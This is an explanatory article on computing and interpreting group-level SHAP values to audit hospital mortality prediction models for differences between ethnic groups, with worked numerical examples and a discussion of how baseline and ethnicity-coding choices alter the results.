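# Group-level SHAP explanations for clinical mortality models, and what differences between ethnic groups show

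## Mortality models, SHAP values and ethnic groups in hospital data

A clinical mortality model estimates the probability that a patient will die, usually before leaving hospital. Many of these models combine dozens of measurements in ways that even their developers cannot see directly, so researchers use separate explanation methods to find which measurements affected a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced one widely used method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP divides a patient's prediction among the patient's features, assigning an amount to each, such as age, blood pressure and, if the model uses it, the ethnicity in the hospital record. Averaging these amounts within each ethnic group shows whether a model relies on the same features for, say, Black and White patients. Differences need careful interpretation,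 because the groups may differ in how ill they are as well as in how the model treats them.

### What goes into a mortality model and what comes out

Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, built four models in the usual way. They used data that staff in American intensive care units had recorded in patients' first 24 hours: vital signs, laboratory values, age, body mass index, admission diagnosis, whether the patient was on a ventilator, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious the patient is. For each vital sign and laboratory test, they kept only the worst reading of the day, meaning the one furthest from a reference value. They excluded patients who stayed less than 24 hours and filled in missing numbers with the average of the training patients.

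The model outputs the probability that a patient will die in hospital. In the data, 10.2% of patients did. A threshold, often 50%, turns the probability into a yes-or-no prediction. The model uses only information from the first day, so it doesn't include later events that affect survival, such as an infection on day four.

Intensive care units used mortality prediction long before machine learning was common in medicine. APACHE IV, a severity score whose inputs Stenwig and colleagues borrowed, is a logistic regression on data from the first 24 hours. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, describe its main use as benchmarking. A hospital compares the total predicted deaths over many patients with the actual deaths to see whether it does better or worse than its patients' condition would suggest. Stenwig and colleagues list further uses, including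 clinical decisions and resource allocation. They also warn that the probability describes a cohort, so a model that works well for comparing hospitals may be a poor guide to an individual patient. An error that falls mainly on one ethnic group would distort the benchmark of a hospital that treats many patients from that group, and could affect those patients' care if clinicians use the model to make decisions.

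### MIMIC and eICU

Much of the published research on these models uses two American databases that researchers can download after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement.

eICU, the source for Stenwig and colleagues, came out of a telehealth programme run by Philips Healthcare. According to Pollard and colleagues it holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients, at 208 hospitals, in 2014 and 2015. MIMIC comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, give the size of version 3.1 as 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022. In an earlier release, 11.6% of intensive care stays ended with a death in hospital, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. Older studies use the predecessor,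 MIMIC-III, from the same hospital.

The two databases have different weaknesses for comparing ethnic groups. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, points out that conclusions from MIMIC-IV may hold only for patients at one Boston teaching hospital. eICU covers far more hospitals, but they have different documentation habits and their data vary in completeness.

Group sizes are a problem in both. In eICU, 77.3% of stays belong to patients recorded as Caucasian, 10.6% to African American, 3.7% to Hispanic, 1.6% to Asian and 0.85% (1,700 stays) to Native American patients. If Native American patients died at the database's overall rate of about 9%, a model would have about 150 deaths from which to learn anything specific to them.

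### How ethnicity gets into the record

Ethnicity in these databases is a category that somebody entered into a hospital system. According to the MIMIC documentation, the field comes from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer records. Staff fill it in at each admission, so one patient can have different entries for different stays. Barlas found that the documentation calls the field "race" in one place and "ethnicity" in another, and found no account of whether patients chose from a form, answered a question or had a category chosen for them.

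The practice matters because the categories are often wrong or missing. In the largest check, which covered primary care rather than intensive care, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the health records of 5.86 million American patients to their census answers in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*. Race and ethnicity were missing for 19.3% of the patients, and for another 8.0% the health record and the census disagreed. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients and highest for Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients, who are also the smallest groups. According to previous research, records disagree partly because intake forms differ in the options they allow, receptionists and clinicians sometimes assign a category themselves, and people change how they describe themselves. About 6% of people gave different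 answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses.

Health records can miss many members of even a large ethnic group. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study by Klinger and colleagues that compared health records with patients' own descriptions. The records identified 70.9% of the people who described themselves as Black and 83.8% of those who described themselves as Hispanic. They rarely labelled someone Black or Hispanic who was not. In data of this kind, a comparison of "Black" with "non-Black" patients counts many Black patients as non-Black.

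Missing ethnicity entries come in several forms. Brown BCBI's *Dataset Demographics*, a set of counts from MIMIC-IV, lists 33 labels for the 223,452 patients with a hospital admission, including "unknown" (9,552 patients), "other" (9,391), "unable to obtain" (2,468) and "patient declined to answer" (998). Analysts commonly merge such labels, and Brown's own condensed version has an "Unknown/Other" category of 23,448 people, more than one patient in ten. A merged group like this can include people who refused to answer, people who arrived unconscious and people whose ethnicity was not on the list, and they may have little in common.

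The combined group also tends to be sicker. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, studied a mortality model on MIMIC-III, where 18.7% of stays in the "Other" group ended in death, against 12.9% for White patients and 9.2% for Black patients. In the same database, patients with no known ethnicity had a 38% higher adjusted hazard of death over 90 days, according to Edhi, Haddad and colleagues (2025) in *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality*. A plausible reason is that the most gravely ill patients cannot answer questions at admission. But in the British emergency department records examined in *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, ethnicity was unknown in 14.9% of records, more often for younger patients and those who needed only low-level care. Auditors who drop patients of unknown ethnicity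 may therefore remove sicker patients from one dataset and healthier patients from another.

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 emergency visits to compare how well risk scores worked across 26 finer racial groups, and found differences that the usual broad categories had hidden.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

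SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where a Shapley value is a player's fair share of a payout that several players earned together. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline, the average prediction the model would give if it had none of the patient's features.

To find the share of one feature, let the features become known one at a time and note how far the prediction moves when that feature's turn comes. The size of the move usually depends on what is already known, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

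$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the model has the patient's values for the features in *S* and the others are unknown. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. In practice, the software replaces the unknown features with values from other patients, called the background data, and averages the model's output over them. The choice of background data affects the result.

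Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from two features: whether the patient is over 75 and whether their blood lactate is high (lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen). It predicts a 4% risk for a patient with neither, 8% for age alone, 12% for high lactate alone, and 48% for both. Age alone adds 4 percentage points and high lactate alone adds 8, so if the effects added up, a patient with both would have a 16% risk. The other 32 points are an interaction between age and lactate.

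Suppose the background data are four patients, one of each kind. The baseline is the mean of 4, 8, 12 and 48, which is 18%. For the patient with both features, if only the age is known, the prediction is the average over the two possible lactate results, (8 + 48)/2 = 28%. If only the lactate is known, it is (12 + 48)/2 = 30%. If both are known, it is 48%.

| Order | Change when age becomes known | Change when lactate becomes known |
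|---|---|---|
| Age, then lactate | 18 → 28: +10 | 28 → 48: +20 |
| Lactate, then age | 30 → 48: +18 | 18 → 30: +12 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +14 | +16 |

The baseline plus the two shares is 18 + 14 + 16 = 48, the model's prediction. The feature added last gets more of the interaction, and averaging the two orders splits it evenly. With two features, the fraction in the formula is always one half, so a plain average is enough.

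Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive way of dividing a prediction among features that has three properties. The baseline and the shares must sum to the prediction. A feature that is absent from the input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its share must not fall. People often give this proof as their reason for preferring SHAP to other methods, but it applies only once the analyst has decided how to represent an unknown feature, so two analysts who decide differently can report different numbers that both satisfy all three properties.

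SHAP values describe how a model makes its predictions, so they can be correct even when what the model has learned is medically odd. Stenwig and colleagues give the example of a patient with a temperature of 40.6°C. In two of their four models, the logistic regression and the random forest, this fever was the second strongest factor pushing the prediction towards survival. Mostly the same features were important overall in all four models, but the effect of individual values on the predicted risk differed considerably.

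### One patient, all patients, one group

The calculation above is a local explanation, meaning that it covers one patient. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe the usual way to build a global explanation, which is to compute SHAP values for many patients and take the mean absolute SHAP value for each feature. Repeating the arithmetic for the other three toy patients gives the following.

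| Over 75 | High lactate | Predicted risk | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 48% | +14 | +16 |
| yes | no | 8% | +6 | −16 |
| no | yes | 12% | −14 | +8 |
| no | no | 4% | −6 | −8 |

The global importance of age is the mean of the absolute values 14, 6, 14 and 6, which is 10 points. For lactate it is 12. If the signs were kept, each feature's positive and negative values would cancel to zero.

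A group explanation averages over the patients in one group, such as everyone recorded as having the same ethnicity. It lies between the other two kinds of explanation, and it can differ between groups even when the model has no information about ethnicity. Age has an importance of 14 points among the toy patients with high lactate and 6 among those with normal lactate. The same model would therefore show a greater reliance on age in an ethnic group whose members more often arrive with high lactate.

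Computing SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation, because a model with 25 features has more than 33 million subsets of features to consider. Three common methods reduce this work. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly for models such as random forests. KernelSHAP works for any model. It switches sets of features on and off and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. DeepSHAP approximates the values for neural networks by calculating the shares for small components and passing them backwards through the network. KernelSHAP is slow enough that analysts often run it on a sample; Stenwig and colleagues used 1,000 samples for the one model that needed KernelSHAP.

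### Measures of performance and fairness

An audit also needs measures of how good the predictions are. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The four models from Stenwig and colleagues scored between 0.816 and 0.871, and APACHE IV scored 0.860 on the same patients.

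Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The random forest had the highest AUROC of the four models, but only about 30% of the patients it gave a 60% risk died.

The false negative rate is the proportion of patients who died whom the model had predicted to survive, at a chosen threshold. It can be high even in a model with a respectable AUROC. The MIMIC-III model that Röösli and colleagues examined, which uses data from the first 48 hours instead of 24, had an AUROC of 0.861 and an accuracy of 89.6%. It identified only 25.5% of the patients who died, a false negative rate of about 75%. Since 11.6% of the test patients died, predicting survival for everybody would have had an accuracy of 88.4%.

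Two fairness criteria use such counts. A model satisfies equalized odds if its true positive rate and false positive rate are each the same across groups. An equal true positive rate means that the model misses the same proportion of deaths in every group. A model satisfies demographic parity if it predicts death for the same proportion of patients in every group. When groups die at different rates, as they do in MIMIC-III, a model can meet both criteria only if it flags survivors as often as it flags patients who die, which makes it useless. Anderson and Visweswaran therefore consider demographic parity rarely appropriate in medicine and use equalized odds in their own work.

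All of these measures compare predictions with outcomes, regardless of which features produced the predictions. A model could miss the same proportion of deaths among Black and White patients while relying mainly on laboratory results for one group and on the admission diagnosis, or recorded ethnicity itself, for the other. SHAP values can reveal this difference, provided that they describe the model as accurately for a group of 1,700 stays as for a group of 155,000. An audit that uses them therefore has to check both whether the model relies on the same features for each group and whether the explanations are equally accurate for each.

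## Calculating SHAP values for a group

An auditor can average an ethnic group's SHAP values with their signs or as absolute values. The two averages give different information, and an audit needs both.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model. Use one trained model for all groups and make no further changes to it.
2. Set aside a test set of patients who played no part in training.
3. Decide on the ethnic groups before looking at any results.
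4. Compute the SHAP values of every test patient, using the same background data for everyone.
5. Split the patients by group and average each feature's SHAP values, once without signs and once with them.

The first step rules out training a separate model for each group. Separate models can differ because of chance variation in training, and comparing them would not describe the one model that the hospital uses.

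The test set matters because a model can fit quirks of its training patients, and SHAP values computed on those patients would show some reliance on features that don't help predict outcomes for new patients. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021) randomly divided 43,005 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, with 60% for training, 20% for choosing between versions of the models and 20%, or about 8,600 stays, for testing. It used only each patient's first stay, which avoids conflicting ethnicity entries for the same patient.

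Fixing the groups in advance stops researchers from redrawing them until a difference appears or disappears. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI that detects prostate cancer on scans, fixes the ethnic groups for its test set as White, Black, Asian and "Other/Not stated". The last group merges patients of mixed, other and unknown ethnicity. This merged group has the drawbacks described earlier, but the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

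An auditor can compare SHAP values between ethnic groups without ethnicity being an input to the model, as long as the ethnicity of the test patients is known. When ethnicity is an input, the audit still has to compare the SHAP values of all the features. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model that ignores the group variable, so that the variable's SHAP value is zero for everyone, but whose predictions still differ between groups because another input is related to group membership.

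Step 4 produces a table with one row per patient and one column per feature. One version of Meng and colleagues' data had 409 features per stay, so 8,600 stays would give about 3.5 million SHAP values. Step 5 reduces each group's rows to two numbers per feature.

### Group importance and signed group mean

Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the SHAP value of feature *j* for patient *i*, and $n_G$ for the number of patients in group *G*. The group importance $I_j(G)$ and the signed group mean $M_j(G)$ are

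$$I_j(G)=\frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i\in G}|\phi_{ij}|\qquad\qquad M_j(G)=\frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i\in G}\phi_{ij}$$

Group importance measures how far a feature typically moves a prediction in the group, in either direction. The signed group mean measures whether the feature raises or lowers the group's predictions on balance. Averaging $|\phi_{ij}|$ over all *n* test patients, instead of only those in the group, gives the global importance $I_j$. *GRASP* (2026), a method for choosing features in patient data, uses this global formula on held-out patients. It also has a "group" score, but its groups are sets of related features, not patients, so that score is not group importance as defined here.

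The two-feature model from the previous section shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 25 of each kind, so the baseline is still 18% and the SHAP values stay the same. Group A has 80 patients and group B has 20.

| Kind of patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of lactate | Patients in A | Patients in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75, high lactate | 48% | +14 | +16 | 15 | 10 |
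| Over 75, normal lactate | 8% | +6 | −16 | 23 | 2 |
| Younger, high lactate | 12% | −14 | +8 | 19 | 6 |
| Younger, normal lactate | 4% | −6 | −8 | 23 | 2 |

Averaging within each group gives these figures, in percentage points of risk:

| | Group A | Group B | Attribution gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group importance of age | 9.4 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Group importance of lactate | 11.8 | 12.8 | 1.0 |
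| Signed group mean of age | −0.7 | +2.8 | 3.5 |
| Signed group mean of lactate | −2.0 | +8.0 | 10.0 |

Group importance differs mainly for age and hardly at all for lactate, while the signed means differ more for lactate than for age. Lactate moves predictions by a similar amount in both groups, but it raises predicted risk for the 80% of group B patients who have high lactate and lowers it for most group A patients, whose lactate is normal.

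The signed mean can also be misleading, because it is zero for a feature that strongly raises the predicted risk for half of a group and lowers it by the same amount for the other half.

### Why the global figure hides small groups

The sum over all patients is the sum over group A plus the sum over group B, and so on for any further groups. Dividing by *n* turns global importance into an average of the group figures, weighted by group size:

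$$I_j=\sum_G \frac{n_G}{n}\,I_j(G)$$

Suppose one group makes up 85% of the patients and another 15%. Lactate has an importance of 0.20 in both groups, in the units of the model's output. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, has an importance of 0.10 in the large group and 0.40 in the small one.

| | Large group (85%) | Small group (15%) | Global importance |
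|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Creatinine | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.145 |

Lactate ranks first globally, with an importance of 0.20 compared with 0.145 for creatinine. In the small group, however, creatinine is the most important feature, with twice the importance of lactate. Creatinine would need an importance of about 0.77 in that group, nearly four times that of lactate, to rank first globally.

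A global SHAP chart for a mortality model mainly reflects the largest ethnic group, and the smaller a group is, the less it affects the global figure. Native American patients account for 0.85% of the stays in eICU. If creatinine had an importance of 0.40 for them and 0.10 for everyone else, its global importance would be 0.103, and a reader of the global chart would not see that the group differed. Creatinine would rank above lactate globally only if its importance for Native American patients were about 12.

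### Why signed means cancel over the whole population

The signed mean is not useful for the whole population, because each feature's signed mean is zero when the background data are all the test patients.

This is easiest to see with an additive model, in which each feature adds its own amount to the prediction regardless of the others. In a linear model, for example, feature *j* adds $\beta_j x_{ij}$, where $x_{ij}$ is the patient's value and $\beta_j$ a fixed coefficient. Whatever the order in which the features become known, learning feature *j* replaces its average contribution with the patient's own, so the SHAP value is

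$$\phi_{ij}=\beta_j\,(x_{ij}-\mu_j)$$

with $\mu_j$ as the mean of the feature over the background data. Differences from a mean always add up to zero over the people who make up the mean. Within a group they usually don't, and the signed group mean is $\beta_j$ times the difference between the group's mean and everyone's mean.

Suppose the coefficient for lactate is 0.2 per unit, and mean lactate is 2.85 in the small group, which has 15% of the patients, and 1.85 in the large one. The overall mean is 0.15 × 2.85 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.0. The signed group mean of the SHAP values is then 0.2 × (2.85 − 2.0) = +0.17 in the small group and 0.2 × (1.85 − 2.0) = −0.03 in the large group, and these cancel when weighted by group size. The model applies the same coefficient to everybody, so the gap of 0.20 comes entirely from the small group's higher lactate, which is a difference in case mix.

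The cancellation also holds for models with interactions, provided that the software fills in unknown features with values from other patients. A SHAP value is then an average over comparisons between the patient and each background patient. Swapping the two patients reverses the sign of each feature's share of the difference in their predictions but not its size. When all patients serve as background, the total includes each comparison in both directions, so the shares cancel. With a smaller background sample, a feature's mean SHAP value over the population is only roughly zero.

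The signed means of a large majority are therefore close to zero. If creatinine has a signed mean of +0.40 in a group with 15% of the patients, its signed mean in the other 85% must be −0.07. Near-zero values for White patients and large ones for a minority don't show that the model is neutral towards one group and biased towards the other. The baseline is the average patient, who resembles the majority simply because that group is larger.

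### Splitting the gap in predicted risk by feature

Signed group means can also show which features account for a difference in average predicted risk between two groups. Lundberg proposed this method in a 2020 workshop paper, and the SHAP documentation includes a worked example, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*.

Since the baseline plus a patient's SHAP values equals the prediction, averaging over the patients in group *G* gives the group's mean prediction:

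$$\bar f(G)=\text{baseline}+\sum_j M_j(G)$$

The baseline is the same for both groups, so it drops out when one mean is subtracted from the other:

$$\bar f(B)-\bar f(A)=\sum_j\bigl[M_j(B)-M_j(A)\bigr]$$

Each term on the right is one feature's signed attribution gap, and the terms add up to the gap in mean predicted risk. In the hospital with 100 patients, the mean predicted risk is 15.3% in group A and 28.8% in group B. Lactate accounts for 10.0 of the 13.5 percentage points between them, and age for 3.5. If the terms don't add up to the gap in an actual audit, there is an error in the SHAP calculation, for instance because the approximation is too rough.

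The documentation illustrates the method with 10,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them women. A tree-based model predicts who will default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. The simulation sets equal default rates for women and men, so any gap in their predicted risk must come from an error. When the simulation makes women's reported income too low, their average predicted risk rises, and the split attributes the increase to reported income.

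Another scenario has two errors at once. Women's job histories look shorter than they are, which raises their predicted risk, and some of their defaults are missing from the training data, which lowers it. The model learns the second error through a score for purchases of a certain brand, which is higher on average for women. The two effects offset each other, so the average predictions for women and men show no measurable gap. Splitting the gap by feature still shows a positive gap for job history and a negative one for the brand score. The errors harm women who don't buy the brand, because their predicted risk is too high, and an auditor who compares only average risks would miss this.

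Unlike the groups in the simulation, ethnic groups in hospital data die at different rates, so even a perfect model would predict different average risks. The concern is any difference between the predicted gap and the gap in actual death rates. The SHAP split can't isolate that difference because it divides only the predicted gap. The SHAP documentation makes the related point that the split looks the same whether women's incomes are really lower or only reported as lower.

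A gap in average predicted risk between two groups can differ from a gap in missed deaths. Limiting both groups to patients who died gives a closer measure of missed deaths, because the differences in SHAP values then show which features made the predicted risk lower for these patients in one group than in the other.

### What equal SHAP values do not guarantee

Mougan and colleagues proved that a model's predictions can differ between two groups even when each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both, not only the same mean. Groups with equal predictions can also have different SHAP distributions.

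Their example for the first half of the lemma can be restated in terms of risk. Suppose a model starts at 20%, adds 10 percentage points if a patient has finding 1, and subtracts 10 if the patient has finding 2. Half of all patients have finding 1, and half have finding 2. Everyone in group A has both findings or neither, while everyone in group B has exactly one.

| | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | SHAP value of finding 1 | SHAP value of finding 2 | Predicted risk |
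|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, half the patients | yes | yes | +5 | −5 | 20% |
| Group A, other half | no | no | −5 | +5 | 20% |
| Group B, half the patients | yes | no | +5 | +5 | 30% |
| Group B, other half | no | yes | −5 | −5 | 10% |

In both groups, each finding has a SHAP value of +5 for half the patients and −5 for the other half. The groups therefore have the same feature importances, signed means of zero, and the same mean risk. But at a threshold of 25%, the model flags half of group B and nobody in group A. The groups differ in how the two findings combine within a patient, which an auditor can't see by looking at one feature at a time.

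Mougan and colleagues illustrate the converse with the sum of two features. In one group the first feature averages +2 and the second −2, and in the other group the averages are reversed. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions do too. But measured against a common baseline, each feature's average SHAP value differs by 4 points between the groups, with opposite signs for the two features.

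Reassuring feature-by-feature SHAP charts can't rule out problems with a model, so an audit has to check error rates separately. It is less troubling when a model reaches the same predictions through different feature contributions, because a group-level audit is partly meant to find such differences.

Mougan and colleagues also show that if the joint distribution of patients' SHAP values is the same in both groups, the distribution of predictions is too, because each prediction is the baseline plus the sum of the patient's SHAP values. To compare the joint distributions, they train a second model to predict a patient's group from the patient's SHAP values. If the distributions are the same, this model can do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, reports AUROCs of 0.62 for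 telling White from Black people and 0.795 for telling Asian people from those in the "Other" category, compared with 0.501 for a randomly assigned group.

In the example with two findings, a flexible second model would tell the groups apart perfectly, because the two SHAP values have opposite signs in group A and the same sign in group B. In hospital data, however, patients' age and severity of illness differ between groups, so a score above 0.5 is almost certain and is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

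### Searching for the subgroup with the largest gap

In the methods described so far, the auditor chooses the groups. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) describes a way to search for them instead. The paper starts with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which a minority steers its bright students towards mathematics while the majority steers its own towards finance. A model that looks for talent among finance students works for most people but fails for the minority, because studying mathematics is the informative feature in that group.

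Chang and colleagues call the quantity they search for the feature importance disparity. In its averaged form, which is the one they report, it is the absolute difference between a feature's mean in a subgroup and its mean over the whole dataset:

$$\text{disparity}_j(G)=\bigl|\,M_j(G)-M_j(\text{everyone})\,\bigr|$$

The disparity's name suggests that it measures group importance, but with SHAP values its formula uses signed means. If all patients serve as background data, the second term is zero, and the disparity is the absolute value of the signed group mean. Like that mean, the disparity can therefore be zero for a feature that matters far more in a subgroup, if the feature's positive and negative SHAP values cancel out.

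The subgroups can combine several protected attributes, such as ethnicity, sex and age, and a person with two ethnicities can count as half a member of each group. The number of combinations grows too fast to check each one, so the algorithm repeatedly trains a simple classifier to pick out the people whose SHAP values for one feature add up to the largest difference. A penalty keeps the subgroup within set size limits, for example 1% to 5% of the data. Chang and colleagues then measured the disparity on people not used in the search.

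On COMPAS, a US dataset on criminal reoffending, the mean SHAP value of age was 0.012 overall and 0.41 in a subgroup of 4% of the people, defined mainly by being Asian American. On Folktables, census data used to predict income, the mean SHAP value of education was 0.023 overall and 0.15 in a subgroup of 3%, also defined mainly by being Asian American. In about half of the comparisons, combining attributes revealed a larger disparity than using any single attribute.

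Large disparities often, but not always, came with large differences in errors. In the COMPAS subgroup with the high value for age, the false positive rate was 40 percentage points above the overall rate. In another subgroup, made up largely of Native American and African American men, the number of prior offences had a much larger effect than overall, but the false positive rate was only about 1 point higher and accuracy about 1 point lower. Chang and colleagues say that a disparity can come partly from a correlation between the feature and the attributes that define the subgroup, and they present the search as a way to choose where to look, not as proof of bias.

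The main obstacle for mortality models is the small number of deaths. A subgroup with 1% of a test set of 8,600 stays has 86 stays and, at the MIMIC-IV death rate, about ten deaths. Because the search picks the most extreme of many subgroups, its result needs checking on new patients even more than a comparison of groups fixed in advance.

### Treating the groups as the players

All the methods above start from SHAP values for individual predictions. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) instead treats the groups themselves as the players in the Shapley calculation. The payout is a measure of the model's performance, such as the true positive rate, divided by the rate that random guessing would achieve.

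Let *v*(1) and *v*(2) be the payout when the model is evaluated on group 1 alone or group 2 alone, and *v*(1,2) when it is evaluated on both together. With no groups at all the payout is zero. Averaging the two possible orders gives the groups' shares:

$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12\,[\,v(1,2)+v(1)-v(2)\,]\qquad\qquad \varphi_2=\tfrac12\,[\,v(1,2)+v(2)-v(1)\,]$$

With two groups, the difference between their shares is *v*(1) − *v*(2), which is the gap in true positive rate apart from the scaling. The calculation therefore adds nothing to a direct comparison of true positive rates. It becomes useful in the next stage, which divides each group's share among the features by computing the metric with different subsets of the features.

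Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested this on census data with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The men's share was 1.047 and the women's 0.565, a gap of 0.482. Because random guessing would identify half of the high earners, this gap corresponds to a difference of about 24 percentage points in the proportion of high earners identified. Given the numbers of high-earning men and women in the test data, the model identified roughly 84% of the men and 60% of the women.

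| Feature | Men | Women | Gap (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | +0.430 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | +0.281 |
| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | +0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |
| All features | 1.047 | 0.565 | +0.482 |

Age and weekly hours help the model find high-earning men but not high-earning women. Marital status helps with both, but more with women, so it narrows the gap in true positive rates. As with the split of mean risk, the features' contributions to the gap can cancel, so a model with equal true positive rates can still depend on different features for each group.

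The size of these contributions depends on the rule for dividing what several players achieve together, and the Shapley value is one such rule. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four others from cooperative game theory. The gap for age was positive under all five rules but ranged from 0.131 to 0.817, and the gap for education changed sign. They therefore call a feature's contribution unequal only if at least three of the five rules agree.

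For a mortality model, the groups-as-players method could show which features account for the model missing more deaths in one ethnic group than in another. Splitting the gap in mean predicted risk among features can't show this directly, because the mean doesn't depend on the classification threshold. However, the groups-as-players method needs a new calculation for every subset of features, whereas group importance, signed group means and the split of the risk gap all come from one table of SHAP values. It makes sense to start with that table and use the groups-as-players method if the true positive rates differ.

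## Settings that change the result: background data, coding of ethnicity, correlated features and scale

Before calculating SHAP values, an auditor has to decide which patients serve as background data, how to code ethnicity, how the software should handle correlated features, and whether the values measure probability or log-odds (a transformation of probability). Changing one of these choices can reverse a finding about an ethnic group even though the model's predictions stay the same.

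### Baseline and coding in a linear model

Suppose a linear model has an ethnicity feature that equals 1 for the 10% of patients recorded as members of a group and 0 for everyone else, with a positive coefficient *b*. With all patients as background, the feature's mean is 0.1, so the formula for linear models from the previous section gives members a SHAP value of *b*(1 − 0.1) = 0.9*b* and everyone else *b*(0 − 0.1) = −0.1*b*.

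Some analysts use fixed values as the baseline instead, often zero for every feature. Members then get *b* and everyone else gets 0.

If the coding is reversed, so that members are 0 and everyone else is 1, the coefficient becomes −*b* and the model's constant rises by *b*, so every prediction stays the same. With all patients as background, the SHAP values also stay the same. With a baseline of zero, they change because zero now represents a member, so members get 0 and everyone else gets −*b*.

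| Setting | Members (10%) | Everyone else (90%) | Signed attribution gap | Global importance of ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients as background, either coding | +0.9*b* | −0.1*b* | *b* | 0.18*b* |
| Zero baseline, members coded 1 | +*b* | 0 | *b* | 0.1*b* |
| Zero baseline, members coded 0 | 0 | −*b* | *b* | 0.9*b* |

An auditor using group importance would conclude from the first two rows that ethnicity matters mainly for the minority, but from the third that it matters only for the majority. Global importance differs ninefold between the two codings. Only the signed attribution gap between the groups stays the same throughout, because in a linear model changing the baseline shifts both groups' SHAP values by the same amount.

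*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with gender. With a zero baseline, the SHAP value of gender for the same man and an equivalent model is 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1. With a mean baseline, both codings give the same value. A zero baseline is also a poor choice for other clinical features, since no adult in intensive care has an age or a lactate of zero. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only where an "informative reference" value exists.

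### Ethnicity as a number or as several columns

Many datasets store ethnicity as one number. Suppose the codes are alphabetical, with Asian as 0, Black as 1, Hispanic as 2, Other as 3 and White as 4. A linear model with coefficient *c* must then add twice as much for Hispanic patients as for Black patients, and four times as much for White patients, only because of the order of the labels. With a zero baseline, Asian patients get a SHAP value of 0 and White patients get 4*c*. If the background is all patients, with roughly the ethnic mix of eICU, the mean code is about 3.5. White patients then get +0.5*c* and Asian patients get −3.5*c*, so the attribution for Asian patients changes from the smallest of any group to the largest in magnitude.

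Renumbering five ethnicity categories and retraining changes a linear model's predictions, while reversing a yes/no feature does not. A tree-based model is less sensitive to the numbering because it can separate any category with enough splits, but a zero baseline would still compare everyone with whichever group has code 0.

The usual alternative is one column per category, with a 1 in the patient's category and 0 elsewhere. SHAP values then count the same fact several times. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) give the example of a non-smoker whose low predicted risk of lung cancer is attributed both to "smoker = no" being 1 and to "smoker = yes" being 0. The remedy is to sum each patient's signed SHAP values across the columns before taking absolute values.

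The order of those steps matters. Suppose the yes/no model above has one column for members and another for everyone else. Coefficients of *b* and 0 give the same predictions as coefficients of 2*b* and *b* with a constant lower by *b*. In the second version, with all patients as background, a member gets 2*b* × 0.9 = +1.8*b* from the first column and *b* × (0 − 0.9) = −0.9*b* from the second, which sum to 0.9*b*, as before. Adding the absolute values instead gives 2.7*b*, three times the correct total.

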